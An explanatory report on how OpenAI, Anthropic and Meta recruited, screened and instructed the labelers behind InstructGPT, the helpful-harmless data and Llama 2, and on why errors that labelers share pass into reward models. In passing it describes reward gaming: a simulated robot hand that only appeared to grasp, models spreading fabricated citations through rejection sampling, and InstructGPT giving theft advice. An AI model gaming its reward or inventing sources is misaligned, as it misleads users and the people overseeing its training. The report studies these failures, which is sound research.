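# The Published Labeling Setups of InstructGPT, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless Data and Llama 2

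## Three labeling projects and the difference between random and shared error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet, which makes it good at continuing a document but unreliable at doing what a user asks. Developers then pay people to read several answers to the same prompt and say which is better, and they use those choices to train the model further. This report calls all of these people labelers, although companies call them contractors, crowdworkers or annotators.

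Many of the mistakes labelers make cancel out once there are enough judgments. But when most labelers err in the same direction, collecting more data doesn't remove the error, and the model learns it as though it were part of answering well. How often that happens depends partly on whom a company hires and what it tells them. Companies seldom publish either, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published both in unusual detail between March 2022 and July 2023.

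### From a choice to a training signal

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps. Developers collect feedback from people, fit a second model to that feedback, and then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly.

Labeling starts with a prompt, such as the question in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) about what happens when you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. The language model writes two or more answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A labeler reads them, and each recorded judgment that one answer is better than another is called a comparison. Much of the method's appeal is that the labeler doesn't have to write a better answer, since most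 people can judge a sonnet more easily than they can write one.

Labelers could not keep up with the last step, in which the language model may write hundreds of thousands of answers. Developers therefore train a reward model to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number, the score. For each comparison, training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

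−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

Here x is the prompt, y_chosen is the answer the labeler preferred and y_rejected is the other one. The reward model r gives answer y the score r(x, y). The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Applied to the difference between two scores, it gives the reward model's estimate of how likely a labeler is to prefer the first answer to the second. The logarithm is natural.

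If the two scores are equal, the estimate is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the estimate is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores hard in the other direction. When labelers judge the same kind of pair many times and pick the same side 70% of the time, the loss is smallest at a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The formula has no term for truth or quality, and its only outside input is which answer the labeler picked.

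In the last step, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. A simpler variant, rejection sampling, has the model write several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

### The three projects

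OpenAI's InstructGPT project came first, in March 2022, and aimed to make GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, follow instructions. Most prompts came from customers who had typed them into a web page for trying OpenAI's models. OpenAI hired about 40 labelers, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for a first round of training. They then ranked sets of four to nine answers for the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model. In the final tests, labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3. These judges were the same labelers or other people from the same vendors, so any bias they shared with the training data would have favored the new model.

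A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described how Anthropic had trained an assistant with 52 billion parameters. Labelers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. In one version of the task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, called red teaming, they deliberately tried to make the model give harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. The project gathered about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. Anthropic calls its reward model a preference model. The company released comparisons that researchers know as the helpful and harmless data, or HH data.

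Meta's project was far larger. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, July 2023) describes chat models that Meta built for anyone to download. Labelers wrote a prompt and chose between two answers, producing 1,418,091 comparisons over 14 weekly batches. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, using the loss above with an added term that favors a wider gap in scores where the labeler had expressed a stronger preference.

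The companies were much more forthcoming about some parts of this work than about others.

| Project | Disclosed | Left unsaid | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | Hiring platforms; criteria of the screening test; a survey of 19 labelers; excerpts from the instructions for the final evaluations | The exact number of comparisons; the wording of the instructions for the training comparisons | Samples of the models' answers on public benchmarks; no comparisons |
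| Helpful and harmless assistant (Anthropic, 2022) | Hiring platforms; how the team picked labelers to keep; the number of comparisons at each stage | How far the pool of labelers changed during the project | The helpful and harmless comparisons |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | Four selection tests and their pass marks; the size of each weekly batch; the recipe for mixing datasets | The number of labelers, their countries and the vendors that supplied them | Model weights in three sizes; no comparisons |

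The last column matters most for what follows. Anyone can download Anthropic's comparisons, judge the same pairs again and count how often the labelers went wrong. For InstructGPT and Llama 2, outsiders have only the published descriptions and the behavior of the finished models, which has many causes besides the labelers.

The projects also overlap. Meta added public datasets to its own comparisons, including both the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of Anthropic's data, and trained its safety reward model on all of Anthropic's red-teaming comparisons. Touvron and colleagues saw no harm from the mixture. But they measured a reward model by how well it predicted labelers' choices, so a model that reproduced an error shared by Anthropic's and Meta's labelers would be scored as correct.

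### Why more labelers do not remove a shared error

A random error is a mistake unrelated to the mistakes of other labelers, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button. Such slips favor either answer equally often. A shared error, which statisticians call a correlated error, is a mistake that many labelers make in the same direction.

Casper and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched it on a flat screen. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, where it only appeared to be grasping. More viewers would not have helped, because they would all have seen the same flat picture.

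A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose n labelers each estimate how much better one answer is than another. Each labeler's error is zero on average and has variance σ², a measure of how widely it scatters. (This σ has nothing to do with the logistic function.) Any two labelers' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of the n estimates then has this error variance:

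Var(mean error) = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The formula comes from adding up n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², and dividing the total by n².

If 40 labelers, roughly the size of OpenAI's team, make unrelated errors, ρ is 0 and the variance of their average is σ²/40, or 0.025σ². If ρ is 0.2, the variance is (0.2 + 0.8/40)σ², or 0.22σ², which is nearly nine times as much. Since 1/0.22 is about 4.5, the average of these 40 labelers is as precise as the average of between four and five independent ones. Even 1,000 labelers would reduce the variance only to 0.2008σ², and no number of them could reduce it below 0.2σ², the variance for five independent labelers.

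The figure of 0.2 is an assumption, and none of the three teams estimated ρ. But even a correlation of 0.05 would make the 40 labelers equivalent to only 13 or 14 independent ones.

Each labeler's error can be split into a part specific to that labeler and a part shared by the whole group. Averaging across labelers reduces the individual part but leaves the shared part unchanged. The shared part also doesn't show up as disagreement, so labelers who all make the same mistake will produce consistent data.

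Anything labelers have in common can raise ρ, such as the same instructions, time pressure or popular misconceptions. Casper and colleagues point out that when labelers choose text to satisfy certain constraints, many may come to prefer evasive answers. They also note that OpenAI selected labelers partly for agreement with its own researchers, which they see as a clear selection effect. Selecting for agreement can lower σ² by removing careless people, but it can also raise ρ by making the remaining errors more alike.

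### How the reward model keeps the shared part

Ouyang and colleagues say that most of their comparisons had only one labeler, to save money, so the averaging happens inside the reward model. The model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on a comparison about pumpkins also changes its scores for answers about tax law. If one labeler dislikes exclamation marks and another likes them, their choices push the same parameters in opposite directions and mostly cancel. But if a confident tone impresses nearly everyone, thousands of comparisons on unrelated subjects push the parameters in the same direction.

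If labelers pick the wrong answer 30% of the time, the effect on the reward model depends on where the mistakes fall. When they are random, the model learns to score the right answer about 0.85 points higher than the wrong one, a smaller gap than it would learn from perfect labels. When they all fall on comparisons where the wrong answer sounds more confident than the right one, the model can predict them from the wording. Doing so lowers its loss, so it learns to give points for confidence.

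Some evidence suggests that reward models mainly learn what labelers have in common. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, and a reward model trained on four of the groups predicted the fifth group's choices almost as well as those of the first four. This result is equally consistent with a shared understanding of what makes a good answer and with a shared error. Individual labelers' errors also cancel out less well when a few people do most of the labeling. At Anthropic, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data when the team first reviewed its labelers. If they contributed equally, each supplied about 4%, enough for one person's habits to have some effect.

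Reinforcement learning then turns a small bias in the reward model into a large one in the language model. Bai and colleagues warn that the language model may exploit any such flaw to raise its score without human judges finding it any better. Rejection sampling shows how quickly this can happen. In the second stage of their project, they mostly had a model write 16 answers and let the reward model choose among them. Suppose that one answer in ten cites an impressive source that does not exist, that the reward model gives a slight bonus for such citations, and that the 16 answers otherwise score the same. An answer with a false citation wins whenever at least one of the 16 has one, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%. False citations therefore rise from 10% of the answers written to 81% of those chosen, however small the bonus.

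Developers have two defenses. The first is a penalty that limits how far training can move the model from its starting point to raise its score. Anthropic set this penalty so low that Bai and colleagues thought it might have been unnecessary. The second is to collect new comparisons of the newest model's answers, as Anthropic and Meta both did weekly. New comparisons help when the reward model has misjudged something that labelers would notice immediately, but they don't correct a shared error, because the labelers will make it again.

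It is often hard to tell from a reward model's failure which of these has happened. In an example that Anthropic's researchers wrote, a user asks how American presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other is long, confident and wrong. It gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win. The reward model strongly preferred the wrong answer. This would happen if labelers had rewarded fluent nonsense, but it might also happen if the text differed from the reward model's training data. Bai and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, since their reward model was trained only on answers written by models. No labeler judged this pair during training, so the example is weak evidence about labelers.

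### When a shared preference is an error

So far "error" has meant any departure from the right answer, but only some comparisons have a right answer. Bai and colleagues report that their labelers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, although the instructions told them that lying isn't helpful. A broken address is a false claim about where to find something, and a labeler could have checked it with one click. Labelers who prefer a false claim to a true one because they believe it, or never check it, are making an error. Bai and colleagues give no count, so the size of the problem is unknown.

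Many comparisons have no such fact to settle them. If most labelers like bulleted lists and a cheerful tone, the model will learn to write that way, and users who prefer plain paragraphs will be worse served. Nobody can show that the labelers' taste is mistaken, but it is fair to object that the labelers may be unlike the people who will use the model.

Values are different again, because the right ranking can depend on the instructions. OpenAI told its labelers to put helpfulness first when they compared answers for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeler could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders at the two stages and be right both times. Ouyang and colleagues write that their model follows the preferences of their labelers and of the researchers who wrote the instructions, and they do not claim that either group is the right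 source.

The variance formula does not distinguish between a misconception, a taste and an instruction that labelers share. All three raise the correlation between labelers, and the reward model learns all three from the labels. Calling a shared preference an error requires evidence from outside the labels, such as a broken link or a figure that a reference book contradicts.

Even then, some cases stay mixed, including the pumpkin. InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict what the cannonball would do because too many factors were involved, then listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues think the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspect the model hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, or candor about the limits of one's knowledge, but they did not test this. If they are right, the labelers were following a sensible instruction,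 and the model learned from them to hedge even when the answer is fairly clear.

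## Who the labelers were and how they were chosen

Before OpenAI hired labelers for InstructGPT, its researchers had seen how much paid labelers' judgments can differ from what a research team wants. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier project that used people's choices to train GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3. The model learned to continue book passages cheerfully or with vivid description, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. The labelers worked through Scale AI, a company that finds people to label data for AI developers. They read four texts at a time and picked the best, guided by short instructions and about 100 examples that the researchers had labeled.

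Afterwards the researchers checked the labels for the cheerful continuations and the Reddit summaries. They sampled 100 questions that five labelers had each answered, and two researchers also answered them. The two researchers picked the same text about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Even careful people can disagree this often, because each of the four summaries usually has some flaw and they may differ on whether a small inaccuracy is worse than a missing point.

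Researchers agreed with labelers much less often than with each other, though the published figures conflict. In the main text, researchers and labelers agree on 38% of the continuations and 46% of the summaries. An appendix table gives those two numbers as the agreement between labelers, and puts agreement between researchers and labelers at 44% and 38%, give or take 5 points. In either version, agreement among researchers is about 36 points above chance, while agreement between researchers and labelers is only 13 to 21 points above it.

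Three labelers judged each summary, and the majority preferred the trained model's summary to one written by a person for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles, which carelessness alone would not explain. The model had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Using the first three sentences of the original as the summary did just as well, beating the human summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news.

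Ziegler and colleagues suspect that many labelers mainly checked whether the sentences were copied from the original, which is quick to do, and admit they failed to notice this. In fairness to the labelers, the instructions warned against inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are also usually accurate. When the researchers read 30 of the model's summaries from each source, they found 26 accurate for one source and 29 for the other. But if most labelers took the same shortcut, a majority vote of three could not correct it.

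Scale AI's quality control might not have caught it either. The company taught the task to a few trusted labelers, collected questions on which several of them agreed, and mixed these in with the real work. Freelancers who did badly on them were dropped. If the trusted labelers were also checking for copying, a freelancer who did the same would have scored well. The project also needed labels fast, because training continued while they came in. By the time Scale AI identified a poor labeler, some of that person's choices had already been used to train the reward model.

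Ouyang and colleagues write that they worked closely with the InstructGPT labelers, as an OpenAI summarization project had done with its own in 2020. Part of their test for candidates checked for the problem seen in 2019, that labelers did not rank answers as the researchers would. They do not cite the 2019 figures as their reason for testing candidates, so the connection is an inference.

### OpenAI's screening test

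OpenAI hired about 40 labelers for InstructGPT through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. It kept the team small so that researchers could talk often with people who did the work full time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that such a group does not represent everyone who will use the model or be affected by it.

The researchers judged each candidate on four things:

1. **Flagging sensitive text.** The researchers marked a set of prompts and answers as sensitive if they could provoke strong negative feelings, for instance by being violent, sexual or political. They then measured how often the candidate agreed.
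2. **Ranking answers.** The candidate ranked several answers to real customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared the result with their own rankings.
3. **Writing answers.** The candidate replied to a few sensitive prompts that called for tact, and the researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7.
4. **Range.** The candidate listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

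The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two measures and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third. These were soft cutoffs, and the team made the final choices by judgment, using records with the names removed. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many people applied, how many questions the test had, or how often the researchers agreed with one another on it. The last figure would be the most useful, because 75% agreement is well below the researchers' own rate if they agree with each other on 95% of rankings, but equal to it if they agree on only 75%.

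The stated purpose of the test was to find people who would recognize sensitive content. Earlier OpenAI projects had mostly dealt with summaries, but most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers, who could type anything. Labelers marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content. A labeler who didn't recognize a slur or a veiled threat couldn't mark an answer down for it, and most comparisons had only one labeler, so nobody else was likely to catch the mistake.

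OpenAI used the fourth question to seek a team that could collectively recognize offensive speech about many different groups. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the law prevented the company from hiring contractors by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates what they felt able to judge and considered their answers.

This may well have broadened the team, but candidates assessed themselves, so a confident person could look more versatile than a modest one. The first measure also worked against this. A candidate from Bangladesh, for example, might flag a remark as insulting that the researchers had marked as harmless because they had never heard the insult. The fourth question was meant to find people with that kind of knowledge, but using it here would lower the candidate's score on the first measure.

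### What an agreement test selects for

There is a strong case for screening labelers to reduce random error. If a test has candidates pick the better of two answers 100 times, someone who clicks at random will match the researchers about 50 times, and someone who reads carefully only some of the time might match them 60 or 65 times. A 75% cutoff excludes both.

A problem arises when the researchers' own labels are wrong. Suppose they mislabeled 10 of the 100 questions. Two candidates each get 72 of the other 90 right, which is 80%. On the 10 mislabeled questions, the first candidate makes the same mistake as the researchers 9 times and the second does so twice.

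| | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the researchers on the 90 correctly labeled questions | 72 | 72 |
| Matches the researchers on the 10 mislabeled questions | 9 | 2 |
| **Agreement with the researchers** | **81%** | **74%** |
| Right on the 10 mislabeled questions | 1 | 8 |
| **Actually right** | **73%** | **80%** |

With a 75% cutoff, the company hires the candidate who answers 73% of the questions correctly and rejects the one who answers 80% correctly.

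The size of this effect depends on two quantities. Let e be the share of questions that the researchers mislabeled, and m the share of those on which a candidate makes the same mistake. Then:

agreement − accuracy = e(2m − 1)

This is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 points too many, for the first candidate and 0.1 × (−0.6), or 6 points too few, for the second. Since m lies between 0 and 1, a score is off by at most e. A team that mislabels 2% of its test questions will misjudge a candidate by at most 2 points, so work on the answer key is worth the effort.

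A hiring choice that changes average accuracy only slightly can still have a large effect on the reward model. Suppose half of all applicants resemble the first candidate and half resemble the second, and that the researchers' mistakes all involve one recognizable kind of answer, such as overcautious ones. If the company hired both types in equal numbers, its labelers would choose wrongly on 55% of comparisons of that kind, and the reward model would learn to score the worse answer about 0.2 points higher, which is log(0.55/0.45). If it hired only the first type, the labelers would choose wrongly on 90% of those comparisons, and the gap would be about eleven times as large, at log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 points. Average accuracy across the whole test would fall only from 76.5% to 73%.

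The 10% figure is invented, and OpenAI has not said how often its researchers got a test question wrong. Many of the questions may have had no right answer, in which case the test only measured whether candidates shared the researchers' taste. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without testing them, but this group only judged the finished models, so its choices never entered the training data.

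### Anthropic's bet on good writers

Anthropic let people start work before choosing among them. It recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace where companies pay people for short online tasks. Workers had to be in the United States and hold a Masters qualification, which Amazon grants to people with a strong record on the site. Bai and colleagues had also tried MTurk's general and international workers and found their data considerably worse in spot checks, but they did not study the difference systematically.

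After workers had submitted conversations, the researchers read those from the roughly 20 people who produced 80% of the data and made a list of "select" workers, based mainly on how sophisticated and varied the conversations were. They also banned a few workers whose data was very poor. They hired more workers through Upwork, with similarly light vetting.

Bai and colleagues chose labelers by their writing, never by whether they picked the better answer. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges of the model's answers, and writing was much easier to check. The researchers later compared their own choices with the labelers' and found that they agreed only about 63% of the time.

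Anthropic had tried scoring labelers on their agreement with one another. Labelers reviewed one another's conversations, rated the two answers at each turn and graded the whole conversation. The results were hard to use. The two answers were harder to tell apart in more sophisticated conversations, so people who often raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores than people who kept to easy ones. A strict cutoff would have removed some of the workers Anthropic most wanted to keep. The models also changed every week or so, which made it hard to compare scores from one month to the next.

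One result from this episode casts some doubt on the idea that good writers are good judges. The researchers considered using people's performance as reviewers to predict how good their own conversations would be, but the reviewing scores agreed poorly with spot checks of those conversations. If reviewing scores measure judgment, then writing well is not much of a guide to judging well. But the idea could still be right, because the scores were unreliable and an unreliable measure will correlate weakly with almost anything.

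Anthropic's method did not reward labelers for repeating its researchers' mistakes about answers, but it may have introduced a different shared preference. People who write long, elaborate messages might also like long, elaborate answers, in which case choosing labelers for sophisticated conversation would also select for that taste. Bai and colleagues did not test for this.

### How pay may have shaped the labels

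Anthropic paid its Upwork labelers by the hour and its MTurk labelers by the task. It tried to keep everyone's earnings significantly above California's minimum wage. When workers reported that some models took longer to respond, it raised the rate per task. It also often paid bonuses to MTurk workers who ran into technical problems.

By a later stage the select group had about 30 members, roughly half from MTurk and half from Upwork, but the MTurk workers supplied 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. Bai and colleagues explain that these workers signed up for more tasks and that their pay encouraged quicker conversations. Across the whole project, about 80% of the data came from MTurk. The similar figure for the 20 most productive workers covers only the early data. The team found it easier to encourage very good conversations on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour.

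Workers paid by the task all have the same reason to hurry. A labeler who opens a link to test it, or looks up a date, earns less per hour than one who trusts the answer. Haste may explain why Anthropic's labelers often preferred answers with broken web addresses. It would also make their mistakes similar, since people in a hurry tend to skip the same checks. The 2019 labelers who seem to have looked only for copied sentences may have been under similar pressure. This is conjecture, because Bai and colleagues do not compare the choices of hourly workers with those of workers paid by the task.

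OpenAI did not publish its rates of pay, but it asked its labelers in an anonymous survey whether they had been paid fairly. Of the 19 who replied, 17 agreed and two were neutral. About half the team did not reply, and unhappy labelers may have been less likely to respond.

### How much a few busy people can count for

When about 20 people produce 80% of the labels, the pool is smaller than its headcount suggests. A standard formula shows by how much. Suppose labeler i supplies a share wᵢ of the labels, and that labelers' errors are unrelated and equally variable. The variance of the pooled error is then σ²Σwᵢ². For n people who contribute equally, the same expression comes to σ²/n. An unequal pool is therefore worth this many equal contributors:

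N = 1/Σwᵢ²

If the 20 people each supplied 4% of the labels, their squared shares add up to 20 × 0.04², or 0.032. Other people supplied the remaining 20%. N is highest if there were so many of them that their squared shares add almost nothing, and even then it is 1/0.032, or about 31. If 100 people shared the remainder equally, N is still about 31.

That is an upper limit, because N is highest when the top 20 contribute equal shares. If five of them supplied 8% each and the other 15 split the next 40% equally, N would be about 23. The later select group was also uneven. If 15 MTurk workers split 80% to 85% of the comparisons equally and 15 Upwork workers did the same with the rest, the 30 people were equivalent to between 20 and 22 equal contributors. N would be 40 for OpenAI's 40 labelers if they all did the same amount of work, but the company has not said how the work was divided.

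These figures assume that labelers' errors are unrelated. If any two labelers' errors have correlation ρ, the variance becomes σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)Σwᵢ²], and the concentration of work among labelers affects only the second term. With ρ at 0.2, a pool equivalent to 31 equal contributors is as precise as 4.4 independent labelers, and no pool can exceed the precision of five. If errors were that correlated, spreading Anthropic's early work over many more people from the same pool would have added very little precision and mainly reduced the influence of individual labelers' habits.

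### Meta's four tests

Meta used outside vendors, and its researchers noticed that the trained model performed markedly differently depending on the vendor and platform. This is about the most direct evidence that who does the labeling affects the result. But Meta gives no figures, and the observation concerns the example answers that people wrote for the first round of training, so it may or may not hold for comparisons.

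The Llama 2 paper describes four tests for candidates.

| Test | Contents | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90% on the first part, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, with two written answers | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80%, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
| 3 | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
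| 4 | Written answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |

Meta does not say whether the people who made its 1.4 million comparisons had to pass these tests. The tests appear in an appendix that deals mostly with written answers, including the rules for writing them and the content managers who approved, corrected or rejected each one. But Meta introduces the tests as a way to choose people for its "different data collection tasks", and two of the four tests involve ranking answers, which would suit comparison labelers.

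If they did, Meta selected for agreement more strictly than OpenAI, at least on paper. Meta's cutoff of more than 26 out of 31 means at least 27, or 87%, while OpenAI's soft cutoff was 75%. Meta's questions may have been easier, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Meta based the answer key for the third test on responses from several team members, which should have removed individual mistakes but would have kept any opinion the whole team shared.

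A test of 31 questions is also short enough for luck to matter. If the questions are independent, a candidate who would agree with Meta 80% of the time in the long run has a 23% chance of passing, and one who would agree 90% of the time has an 81% chance. Candidates had to pass three other tests, so a lucky score on this one would not have been enough to get hired.

### What the surveys recorded

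OpenAI and Anthropic both surveyed their labelers. Anthropic reported separately on its select workers and on a larger group of general MTurk workers. Meta published no headcount or demographic figures for its labelers.

| | OpenAI (19 people) | Anthropic, general (115) | Anthropic, select (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
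| Black | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 64% | 71% |

The percentages in the first column are based on very few people. OpenAI's nationality figures are consistent with 18 replies, from four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. The whole team had about 40 people, so it could have included anywhere from 3 to 25 Americans.

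In OpenAI's published table, 53% of the labelers described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian and 17% had American nationality. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of what five companies have disclosed about this kind of training, misreports these figures as the shares based in Southeast Asia and the United States. The table has no question about where people lived. The 53% comes to ten people, although only four respondents were Filipino. The table has no category for South Asians, so some of the Bangladeshi respondents may have chosen Southeast Asian as the nearest one.

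Anthropic's select workers regularly received the high-priority tasks, while its general workers mostly did red teaming, on a less regular schedule. The general workers' views would therefore have had the most influence on the red-teaming comparisons. The general workers were also older and whiter than the select workers, and only one of the 115 identified as Hispanic, Latino or Spanish, compared with nearly one in five people in the United States.

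Both surveys were anonymous, so neither company could use them to check whether, say, younger labelers chose differently from older ones. Anthropic's figures also count each person once, however many comparisons that person made, so even if they describe the workers accurately, they might poorly represent the people behind a typical label.

OpenAI's labelers came from at least ten countries, so they may have been less likely than Anthropic's to share mistakes that come from growing up in one place. But OpenAI also chose them partly for ranking answers as its own researchers did, which may have made their judgments more alike than their range of nationalities suggests. The survey data are not enough to determine which effect was larger.

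Companies have since disclosed less. Chalkidis found nothing further about hiring or selecting labelers in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. For Claude 3, released in 2024, Anthropic wrote that outside data work platforms engage and manage its workers. It also listed the kinds of tasks they do. Its document for Claude 4 contains a similar statement.

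## What the labelers were told to prefer

A labeler comparing two answers needs some idea of what "better" means. When one answer is more useful and the other more accurate, labelers who decide for themselves will weigh those qualities differently. The purpose of a written rule is to make their choices consistent, but if the rule is poor, nearly everyone who follows it will make the same mistake.

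### OpenAI's changing instructions

OpenAI trained its labelers before they started, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Labelers had only the prompt to work out what a customer wanted, and they skipped it if the request was very unclear. They usually also skipped prompts on subjects they knew too little about, though some used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak.

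Labelers marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labelers could misunderstand what a customer meant. If most labelers misread a kind of prompt in the same way, the reward model would learn to favor answers that fit their misreading instead of what the customer meant.

OpenAI revised the InstructGPT labeling instructions throughout the project. At first, labelers marked whether each answer was potentially harmful. OpenAI dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. For example, toxic text could do harm in a public chatbot but help a developer train a toxicity filter. Labelers instead answered narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violence or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. OpenAI has not published the dates of its revisions, so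 nobody outside the company can tell which comparisons followed which version.

In a test of whether models could continue a rude sentence politely, labelers scored how natural each continuation was. OpenAI's instructions define the scores 1, 4 and 7, with 7 the best, but in a later example a plausible continuation gets a 2. The example is probably left over from an earlier scale that ran from 0 to 2.

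The most important change in InstructGPT's labeling instructions was that labelers put helpfulness first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues write that the evaluation order reflects what they really care about. They didn't use it in training because they would have had to decide when the model should refuse a request. Customers' applications carry different levels of risk, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

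For the final evaluations, OpenAI wrote down how to settle conflicts. Labelers were usually to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer, but to prefer the more helpful one if all of these conditions held:

- It was much more helpful than the other answer.
- It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task was not in a high-stakes area, such as medicine, law, therapy or loan applications.

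If two answers were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, labelers gave the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user. If they couldn't tell, they marked a tie. In borderline cases they asked themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

The order of priorities can decide which answer wins a comparison. When a user asked InstructGPT how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, its suggestions included switching bar codes and bribing an employee. A refusal beats this answer under the final rule, because theft advice is much more than slightly harmful, but the advice can win under the training rule because it does what the user asked. Ouyang and colleagues say that following harmful instructions is perhaps the model's greatest limitation. The training priority is a natural explanation, although a language model might also give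 such advice without any training on comparisons.

Words such as "much" and "slightly" still left room for disagreement, and labelers could take hard cases to the chat room. When a researcher answers a question there, the whole team can read and apply the answer. This reduces random error from separate guesses but spreads any mistake the researcher makes. Ouyang and colleagues count these replies among the ways their own preferences entered the model. They also call for more study of how instructions and the design of the labeling software affect the data.

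### How open Anthropic's task was

Bai and colleagues write that they largely let labelers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset.

The appendix to Anthropic's paper describes the instructions its labelers received. Basic instructions appeared in a pop-up box and stayed available during the conversation. For the helpfulness task, a link led to a longer page, where Anthropic asked labelers to favor the kind of help a friend or an expert would give. Anthropic also warned them that the model often made up facts, statistics and websites, asked them to check specific claims, and provided a set of graded sample answers.

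| Request | Sample answer | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta | Quotes $317 for October 8 | Terrible, since the model could not know this |
| | Admits it has no current prices and estimates a few hundred dollars | Correct and suitably humble |
| | Says only that it can't search the internet | Good, but less helpful |
| How to introduce a new dog to a cat | Asks for a description of the pets | Friendly but indirect |
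| | Recommends a website | Suspect, since the model often invents websites |
| | Gives wrong advice with a made-up statistic | Incorrect and overconfident |
| | Claims to have asked its son, who knows about animals | Misleading and dishonest |
| | Advises a slow introduction, and a professional if problems arise | Correct and suitably humble |

The approved answer about flights bases its price estimate on a distance of roughly two thousand miles, but Dallas and Atlanta are a little over 700 miles apart. The estimate is still reasonable, and the error hardly affects the lesson. The researchers who warned about false claims nevertheless appear to have missed this one, in an answer with exactly the modest tone they recommended.

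Anthropic also talked to its select workers every day on Slack, where it announced new tasks and discussed difficult cases. Partway through the project, it sent them more advanced suggestions, such as asking why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, to see whether the model contradicted them. It also suggested asking for vital information and treating a confident mistake as harmful.

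Anthropic's labelers could talk about anything and had wide freedom to decide what made one honest answer more useful than another, but they had much less freedom in judging invented facts, false claims to be human, needless questions and humility. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic published no rule for weighing a large gain in helpfulness against a small loss of accuracy. Its examples mostly contrast good answers with plainly bad ones, so a labeler facing a very useful answer with one doubtful detail had to rely on intuition.

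It is also unclear how many labelers absorbed the guidance. They had to follow a link to see the graded examples, and Bai and colleagues don't report how many did. The Slack discussions reached only the select workers, though those workers did the high-priority tasks. The discussions also made the crowd's judgments less independent, since people who discuss hard cases with the same researchers every day tend to agree about them.

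### Choosing the more harmful answer

When Anthropic's red teamers picked the more harmful of two answers, the company treated the other as the better answer in training. Bai and colleagues chose this arrangement because it let red teamers exploit the model fully, which suited the company's other research on harmful behavior.

The conversation continued from whichever answer the labeler picked. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are harmful and that the two answers at each turn are independent. A red teamer who always picked the more harmful answer would continue from a harmful one 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²), compared with 9% (0.3²) for someone who always picked the less harmful one. After the first turn, red teamers were therefore often comparing answers in a conversation that already contained a harmful one.

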